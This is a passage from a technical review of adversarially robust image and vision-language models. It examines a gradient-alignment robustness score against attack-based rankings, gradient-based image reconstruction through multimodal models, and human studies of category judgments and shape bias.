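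Dice counts only exact overlap. If both maps contain the same vertical line but it is one pixel further right in one of them, the overlap is zero. This may be one reason moderate smoothing helped in Wang and colleagues' tests. They also used SSIM, which compares the maps' averages and variation within small windows, and the mean of the Dice and SSIM scores.

Keeping only the signs makes models easier to compare. A language model that writes long answers may have much smaller gradients than a classifier, but rescaling a gradient doesn't change its signs.

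### Agreement with attack-based rankings

Wang and colleagues tested 38 models, comprising two groups of ordinary image classifiers, seven CLIP-type models and five versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The LLaVA versions differed only in their image encoders, which were ordinary CLIP, TeCoA, FARE, Sim-CLIP and the encoder from the LEAF project. The test images were 1,000 celebrity portraits and 1,000 photographs of places, split into batches of ten.

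Within each group, they ranked the models by SGA score and compared this ranking with one based on accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. For the CLIP and LLaVA groups, the attack had a budget of 8/255. Agreement is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

As a control, they shuffled the pixel positions in each gradient and recomputed the scores. The shuffle kept each pixel's three colour values together, so it destroyed the spatial pattern but preserved the values.

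| Group | Models | Pairs | Portraits | Places | Portraits, shuffled | Places, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, ℓ2 attacks | 13 | 78 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Classifiers, ℓ∞ attacks | 14 | 91 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| CLIP-type models | 7 | 21 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA | 5 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Agreement was above chance in every group. With LLaVA, scoring all five models on ten images took 104 seconds on one GPU when the settings were fixed in advance.

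The shuffling test shows that the position of the gradient values matters, especially for CLIP and LLaVA. For the classifiers, much of the agreement remained after shuffling, so the values themselves carried some information about robustness. LLaVA's 0.34 is a little odd, since a score with no information should give about 0.5. It varied by only about 0.015 across five shuffles, so an unlucky shuffle doesn't explain it. Some other property of the gradients apparently ranked these five models roughly backwards.

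For the CLIP-type models, it's less clear that the spatial pattern adds much to simpler gradient measures. An older method divides the model's margin between its top two classes by the length of the gradient, without accounting for where the gradient is large. It reached 0.78 on portraits and 0.71 on places, not far behind SGA. For LLaVA, which has no fixed classes, an adapted version reached only 0.63 and 0.56.

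### How much five LLaVA models can tell

Five models form only ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the agreement by 0.1. Ordinary CLIP is much easier to attack than the other four models and appears in four of the pairs. A method that always put ordinary CLIP last and ordered the other four at random would average 0.70, as high as SGA's result on places and only slightly below its result on portraits. The LLaVA figures are therefore weak evidence that SGA can distinguish one robust encoder from another.

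The attack-based ranking of the robust encoders is uncertain too. The test used 686 questions that all five models had answered correctly without an attack. Under attack, LLaVA answered 91.1% of them correctly with FARE, 89.5% with Sim-CLIP, 87.3% with LEAF's encoder and 85.3% with TeCoA. The gaps of about two points between adjacent encoders in this ranking are only slightly larger than the sampling error for 686 questions.

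The attack was also mild. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP still answered 57.6% of the questions correctly, whereas the stronger attack by Schlarmann and colleagues reduced its accuracy on VQAv2 to zero with half the budget. The two tests select and score answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the DAFT paper, Wang and colleagues likewise found that LLaVA with ordinary CLIP failed almost completely at 8/255.

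A stronger attack might also change the ranking. In the DAFT tests at 8/255, TeCoA was 0.8 points ahead of FARE on question answering, and Schlarmann and colleagues found it 1.2 points ahead on VQAv2 at 4/255. In the ranking used to judge SGA, FARE came first and TeCoA fourth. Errors in that reference ranking could therefore account for some of SGA's apparent errors and some of its apparent successes.

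The choice of settings also matters. Wang and colleagues defined 4,608 combinations of sign threshold, smoothing, edge threshold and overlap score. For each batch, the results in the table use the combination that spread the models' scores furthest apart, which can be chosen without knowing the models' robustness. A combination chosen on image classifiers and kept fixed gave LLaVA 0.83 on portraits and 0.77 on places. These runs also used larger images, so the settings may not fully explain the difference from the table.

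When Wang and colleagues used the correct ranking to choose the settings, agreement for LLaVA rose to 0.99 and 1.00. They take this as a sign of how well SGA could work with suitable settings. But five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, so with 4,608 combinations of settings to choose from, it may be easy to find one that gives the right order on a particular batch by chance.

Using more images won't necessarily help. For settings chosen in advance, Wang and colleagues proved that the chance of K images putting two models in the wrong order is at most

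exp(−K · Δ² / (2r²)),

where Δ is the true gap between the models' average scores and r is the range of scores that single images can give. With a gap of 0.05 and a range of 0.2, this limit is 73% for ten images and 4% for a hundred. However, the "right" order here is the one that SGA would give with unlimited images. If that order differs from the models' robustness, more images only make the same mistake more reliable. For LLaVA, agreement on places was 0.70 with one image and still 0.70 with ten.

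### A robust CLIP with a low gradient score

In the CLIP-type group, a ViT-L/14 trained with TeCoA was the most robust of the seven models under attack, with 30.4% accuracy at 8/255. But it ranked fifth by SGA in 84% of the portrait batches and all of the place batches.

A weak PGD attack is unlikely to explain this result. In the classification tests described earlier, which used stronger attacks at 4/255, TeCoA ViT-L/14 kept 44.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 35.3% for TeCoA ConvNeXt-B. The ConvNeXt ranks higher on SGA, so SGA seems to predict robustness incorrectly here.

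If this one model is moved to fifth place in the attack-based ranking, agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.97 on portraits and from 0.77 to 0.96 on places, so SGA orders the other six models almost perfectly. But the result also implies that SGA typically ranks all three ViT-L/14 models in the bottom three. Two of them are the easiest to attack, so part of SGA's agreement with the attack-based ranking may come from differences in network type.

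Wang and colleagues found other signs that architecture matters. The gradients of convolutional networks formed fairly continuous patterns, while those of ordinary Vision Transformers were more fragmented and followed the patches. SGA also ranked models less accurately within the transformer groups. Being a transformer can't fully explain the TeCoA model's low score, because SGA ranked the group's two ViT-B/16 models, which are also transformers, above it. The ViT-L/14 models are larger, have slightly smaller patches and started from OpenAI's weights instead of LAION's, and any of these differences could contribute.

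The LLaVA comparison avoids this problem because all five encoders have the same architecture, but it is too small to support firm conclusions.

### Matching edges is not the same as matching meaning

SGA is a more objective test than looking at a few selected gradient pictures, as Ganz and Elad did with CLIPAG, because it applies the same calculation to every model and uses randomly chosen images. But it measures a much narrower property than perceptual alignment.

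The score is nearly the same for a gradient and its opposite, because reversing every sign swaps black and white but leaves the edges in place. A gradient that would make a dog more visible therefore scores about the same as one that would erase it. Someone generating an image by following the gradient needs to distinguish the two.

The score also doesn't depend on whether the outlines belong to the object in the question. If LLaVA answers a question about a ball and its gradient traces the dog beside it, the dog's edges still count as a match. A gradient that traced every outline in the picture, whatever the question, could score very highly.

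The LLaVA test was unlikely to detect such errors because Wang and colleagues paired each portrait or image of a place with a VQAv2 question written about a different photograph. A portrait might come with a question about a bus. The gradient then shows what affects the model's answer to a question that may make no sense for the image. This is acceptable for comparing robustness, but it provides little evidence about whether a gradient highlights the right object.

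The study had no human judges either, so it doesn't show that people would find the higher-scoring gradients easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues claim only to have found a measurable sign of robustness, and they leave open why edge alignment should accompany robustness in general.

*GLIMPSE* (2025) argues that standard gradient-based explanations are noisy in deep networks and may not reflect what the model used to produce its answer. It proposes a new way to explain the answers of multimodal models.

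### Generating images through a whole language model

A more direct test would start from noise and follow the gradient to see whether a picture appears, as researchers have done with CLIP. No one seems to have published such a test through a whole multimodal language model with a robust image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues say they did not examine how robust encoders affect explainability or perception-related tasks. The closest evidence is the writing that seemed to appear in the attacked images in *Double Visual Defense*, but those images started as photographs, not noise.

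Several groups have tried generating images by optimizing pixels through ordinary encoders. Park (2025), in *Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces*, used BLIP, an image-captioning model. Park started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to make the caption "A red apple on a wooden table" more probable. BLIP initially captioned the noise as a television screen with a red background, and after ten steps as a green background with small squares. It produced the target caption by step 100 and still did at step 10,000, but Park judged the resulting images incoherent.

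The search also produced the apple caption within 100 steps when it started from a photograph of bananas. These experiments used only one target sentence, and Park judged the images by eye. Still, the result resembles that of inverting ordinary CLIP, where the image matched almost perfectly in the embedding but looked like noise.

Jain and Stergiou (2025), in *MIMIC*, ran a larger test on four multimodal models built on the language models LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They asked each model what the image showed, offering two options such as a tiger and a dog, and adjusted the pixels to make the target answer more probable. They then added a loss that kept the mean and variance of the activations in each encoder layer close to those for real images of the target, and a set of image priors that favoured smooth, natural-looking pictures.

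The table gives the FID for 1,000 targets (lower is better).

| Language model | Answer probability only | With feature statistics | With image priors as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 421.6 | 317.5 | 178.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 469.4 | 340.1 | 184.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 404.5 | 326.8 | 162.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 389.5 | 277.6 | 145.2 |

Following the answer's gradient alone gave very poor images with all four models. The complete method produced recognisable ones, such as a macaw with red and green feathers and a library with bookshelves. However, it used feature statistics from real pictures of each target, which provided information about the target's appearance that didn't come from the language model. The results therefore don't show how much the language model contributed to the images.

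Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, used an even stronger prior. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 and three other models to name the people in a set of photographs, then tried to reconstruct the faces from the names. Because searching over pixels is slow and often fails, they adjusted the input of StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on other faces. The generator ensured that every result looked like a face, so the gradient was needed only to move the result closer to the right one. Human judges counted 61.2% of the reconstructions as successful.

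The gradient that reached the image must therefore have carried some information about each person's appearance, even without robust training. The amount depended on the word. Nguyen and colleagues found that some tokens in an answer draw heavily on the image, while others follow mostly from the preceding text. Their best method gives each token's loss a weight equal to its share of the answer's total attention to the image:

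βᵢ = αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ,

where αᵢ is the attention that token i pays to the image. Suppose a breed name has three tokens with attention values of 6, 3 and 1. Their weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the first token has the most influence on the reconstruction. This fits the chain-rule argument, since each token sends back a different v through the same encoder.

Researchers could test what robust training adds by running Croce and colleagues' simple search through LLaVA, starting from a grey image and using no generator or image prior. They could compare an ordinary encoder with a robust one, each with and without adversarial training of the language model, to see whether J or v is the main obstacle to a readable picture. People who hadn't seen the target answers could then say what the pictures showed.

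## Testing robust models against human category judgments

Asking people what a picture shows is also a direct way to test whether a model sorts images into categories as they do. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper, Lapid and Golan did this with adversarially trained image classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Their main result was that four robust models predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss. Part of that result follows from how they made the images, but they ran a second comparison that avoids this problem.

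### Images that divide two models

The four classifiers were two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L). All were adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation size of 4/255, and they kept 42% to 62% accuracy under attacks of that size.

Reznik and colleagues tested them on controversial stimuli, which are images optimised to make two models give different answers with high confidence. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) had introduced this method with small images, changing the pixels directly. When both models were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the results. The new study therefore searched only among images that BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, could produce:

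1. Choose two models and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for ResNet-101 and "golden retriever" for Swin-L.
2. Draw 22 candidate inputs for BigGAN from a probability distribution. Each input has 128 numbers for random variation and two that set the mix of the classes.
3. Generate the images and compute −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(golden retriever) for each, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities.
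4. Shift the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest values, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The value in step 3 is low only when both models give their targets a high probability. It is 0.21 if each gives 0.9, but 4.6 if one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The search uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't distort it.

Eight classes, six pairs of models and three images per combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 of them, so every image received ten judgments. For each image, participants chose between the two target classes and marked their choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

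### Why the models average 50%

On the images made to target each model, ViT-B/16 matched 48.6% of participants' individual choices, Swin-L 49.3%, ConvNeXt-L 50.8% and ResNet-101 51.3%. The majority vote of the other nine participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the participants' answers were far from random.

But the four scores average exactly 50.0%, and they would average about that however people answered, even at random, because each answer agrees with exactly one of the two models in a pair. If nine of ten people see a lion in the example image, ResNet-101 scores 90% on it and Swin-L scores 10%.

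Reznik and colleagues argue that the design did not force all four models to score near chance. They simulated people whose choices followed one model's preferences, with some random variation, and that model scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images. Any one model could therefore have scored well above chance, but all four could not have done so together. If one scored 86%, the other three would have to average about 38%.

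The near-chance scores therefore show that none of the four models predicts human judgments much better than the others, but they don't measure how closely the models match people in general. Two classifiers that each agreed with people on 99.9% of ordinary photographs would still average 50% on images chosen because the classifiers disagree.

The same arithmetic applies to the images on which all ten participants agreed. The models scored 45.3% to 54.5% on those, again close to the forced average. For each of these images, a robust classifier preferred a category that all ten people rejected, and each of the four models did this on roughly half of the unanimous images made to target it. Robust training at 4/255 therefore does not prevent such errors. Because the search was designed to find these errors, their number is weak evidence of how often they occur elsewhere.

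A measure that uses confidence is not tied to 50% in this way. It ranks a person's answers by confidence and a model's answers by strength of preference, then compares the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. So the convolutional networks tended to have slightly stronger preferences when people agreed with them.

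### Images made with other models

The second comparison tested each of the four classifiers on images made so that two of the other three would disagree. The design does not predetermine the tested classifier's answers on these images, so a model that categorised like people could score about as well as people do. The four models matched 64.6% to 72.0% of people's individual choices.

Reznik and colleagues then tested another 17 robust ImageNet classifiers that had not been used to make the images. They scored between 60.7% and 73.2%, with a mean of 67.3%. Two participants who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time, which is a fairer benchmark than the majority vote because the vote averages out individual differences. The models' mean was 14.0 percentage points below this benchmark (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Their average margin over the 50% expected by chance was a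 little over half that of a second participant.

This is the study's best evidence of a mismatch. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because all the images came from a search for disagreement between robust classifiers. Some of the 17 models also have the same architecture as models used in that search, and any errors common to both would lower their scores. However, the 17 models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't seem to share one consistent, non-human way of categorising.

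More robust models did not match human category judgments measurably better. But the 17 models had fairly similar robust accuracy, and with so few models a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. The study also included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved models towards human categories or away from them. The earlier work with small images suggests that it moves them closer, because when a robust model and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust model.

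Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of its training images. It does not directly specify where category boundaries should fall in the large regions beyond that distance.

### Three meanings of "human-aligned"

This limit matters because researchers call a model human-aligned on three different grounds:

- **Readable gradients:** the pixel changes that raise a score look to people like the thing being scored.
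- **Agreement on similarity:** the model and people pick the same image as the closer match.
- **Agreement on categories:** the model and people give an image the same name.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a classifier might compute w · x + b for an image x and answer "lion" when the result is positive. Its gradient is w, so raising b makes it label more images as lions without changing the gradient. The gradient can therefore be readable even when the boundary is badly placed. CLIP's similarities between images can also be right when its categories are wrong. If someone swapped the text embeddings of "lion" and "golden retriever", CLIP would mislabel both animals, but the distances between images would stay the same.

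In experiments, adversarial robustness and similarity to human perception are only partly correlated. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the robust accuracy of 118 vision models with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure resemblance to human behaviour or to recordings from primate brains. The average behavioural score explained 7.1% of the variation in robust accuracy under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with it under the two stronger ones. Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors, especially those that test whether a model relies on an object's shape or its texture. The strongest attack had a budget of only 1/255, so the results may not hold at the budgets used to train robust CLIP models.

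Different measures of human alignment can also rank models differently. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained joint energy-based models, the kind of classifier that inspired CLIP-JEM, with different weights on classifying images and on modelling the images' probability. The models relied on the same image regions as people most closely when the weight on modelling probability was about 0.3, but matched people's uncertainty best when it was about 0.8. The study tested neither CLIP models nor adversarial training, so its result bears only on how to measure alignment.

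In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognise the category of images reconstructed from a model's activations. They started from noise and optimised an image until its activations at one stage of a network matched those of a natural image, much as in the feature inversion experiments with R-CLIP. People then assigned each reconstructed image to one of 16 categories. For ten standard vision models, human recognition fell to near chance when the images were matched at the latest stages, although the models still classified them correctly. Some changes to training or architecture helped, but in every model the late-stage images remained much harder for people to recognise than natural ones.

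They also found that how well people recognised one model's images was closely related to how well other models recognised them. This makes it more reasonable to judge R-CLIP's reconstructions with DINO, as Croce and colleagues did, but DINO's judgments don't replace asking people to name what they see.

### What is known about CLIP

All 21 models in the November study are classifiers with a fixed list of ImageNet classes. No one seems to have run a similar test on a robust CLIP. Croce and colleagues compared R-CLIP with people only on similarity, where it improved clearly in 2AFC tests but little, if at all, on the more conceptual THINGS judgments. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) used CLIP, FARE and TeCoA to push photographs towards the text of another class, with budgets of up to 64/255. Changes that large are easy to see, but the study did not test whether people would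 recognise the new class.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examined how ordinary CLIP's categories differ from human ones. It started from random noise and adjusted the images until their cosine similarity with a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6, about twice what a matching photograph usually gets. The resulting images still looked like noise. They varied substantially in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs, and the figure was much the same when the prompt was a string of random letters. More robust CIFAR-10 classifiers accepted a much narrower range of images, but even the most robust ones produced recognisable images for only a few classes, such as horses and dogs. The paper did not test a robust CLIP.

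Shape bias is one of two standard measures that could test R-CLIP's categories without new human data. It uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat-shaped figure with the surface of a clock. The score is the share of shape answers among answers that match either the shape or the texture, and people score 0.96.

Error consistency measures whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same images. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

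κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose a person is right on 70% of images and a model on 80%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 56% of images and both wrong on 6%, so the expected agreement is 62%. If they are both right or both wrong on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.34.

Existing results make it hard to predict R-CLIP's shape bias. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), shape bias in ImageNet classifiers rose steadily with the strength of adversarial training. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also found a strong preference for shape. But R-CLIP is also fine-tuned on ImageNet, and *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that ordinary ImageNet fine-tuning weakens CLIP's shape bias,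 while fine-tuning with a contrastive loss preserves it. TeCoA's loss partly resembles a contrastive loss, but FARE's does not.

Accuracy on sketches is indirect evidence of how well a model recognises shapes, since sketches contain little of an object's natural texture. In Wang and colleagues' tests of ΔCLIP and earlier models, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 59.6% on ImageNet-Sketch and its FARE version, trained at 2/255, scored 59.7%. On ObjectNet, which has photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 53.4%. TeCoA showed a similar pattern. Robust fine-tuning thus seems to impair shape recognition less than other abilities, but these results don't show which cue the encoder relies on when shape and texture conflict.

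A high shape bias would also be weak evidence of human-like categories. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that, on the usual test, adversarial training increased shape preference more than training models specifically to use shape did, which suggests that the test may overstate the effect. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) raised the shape bias of an ordinary CLIP ViT-H/14 to the human level by blurring the images, without retraining the model. The last column gives accuracy on the benchmark's distorted and stylised images.

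| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64×64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Wolff and colleagues attribute this to how the human data were collected. Participants saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision picks up mainly coarse detail at such short exposures. The best blur filter roughly matched this loss of fine detail.

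Robust training also makes an encoder less sensitive to fine detail, so R-CLIP might score higher on both measures for that reason alone. A fair test would compare R-CLIP with ordinary CLIP on blurred images as well as sharp ones. If blurring made ordinary CLIP match human judgments as closely as R-CLIP does, the gain would not require adversarial training.
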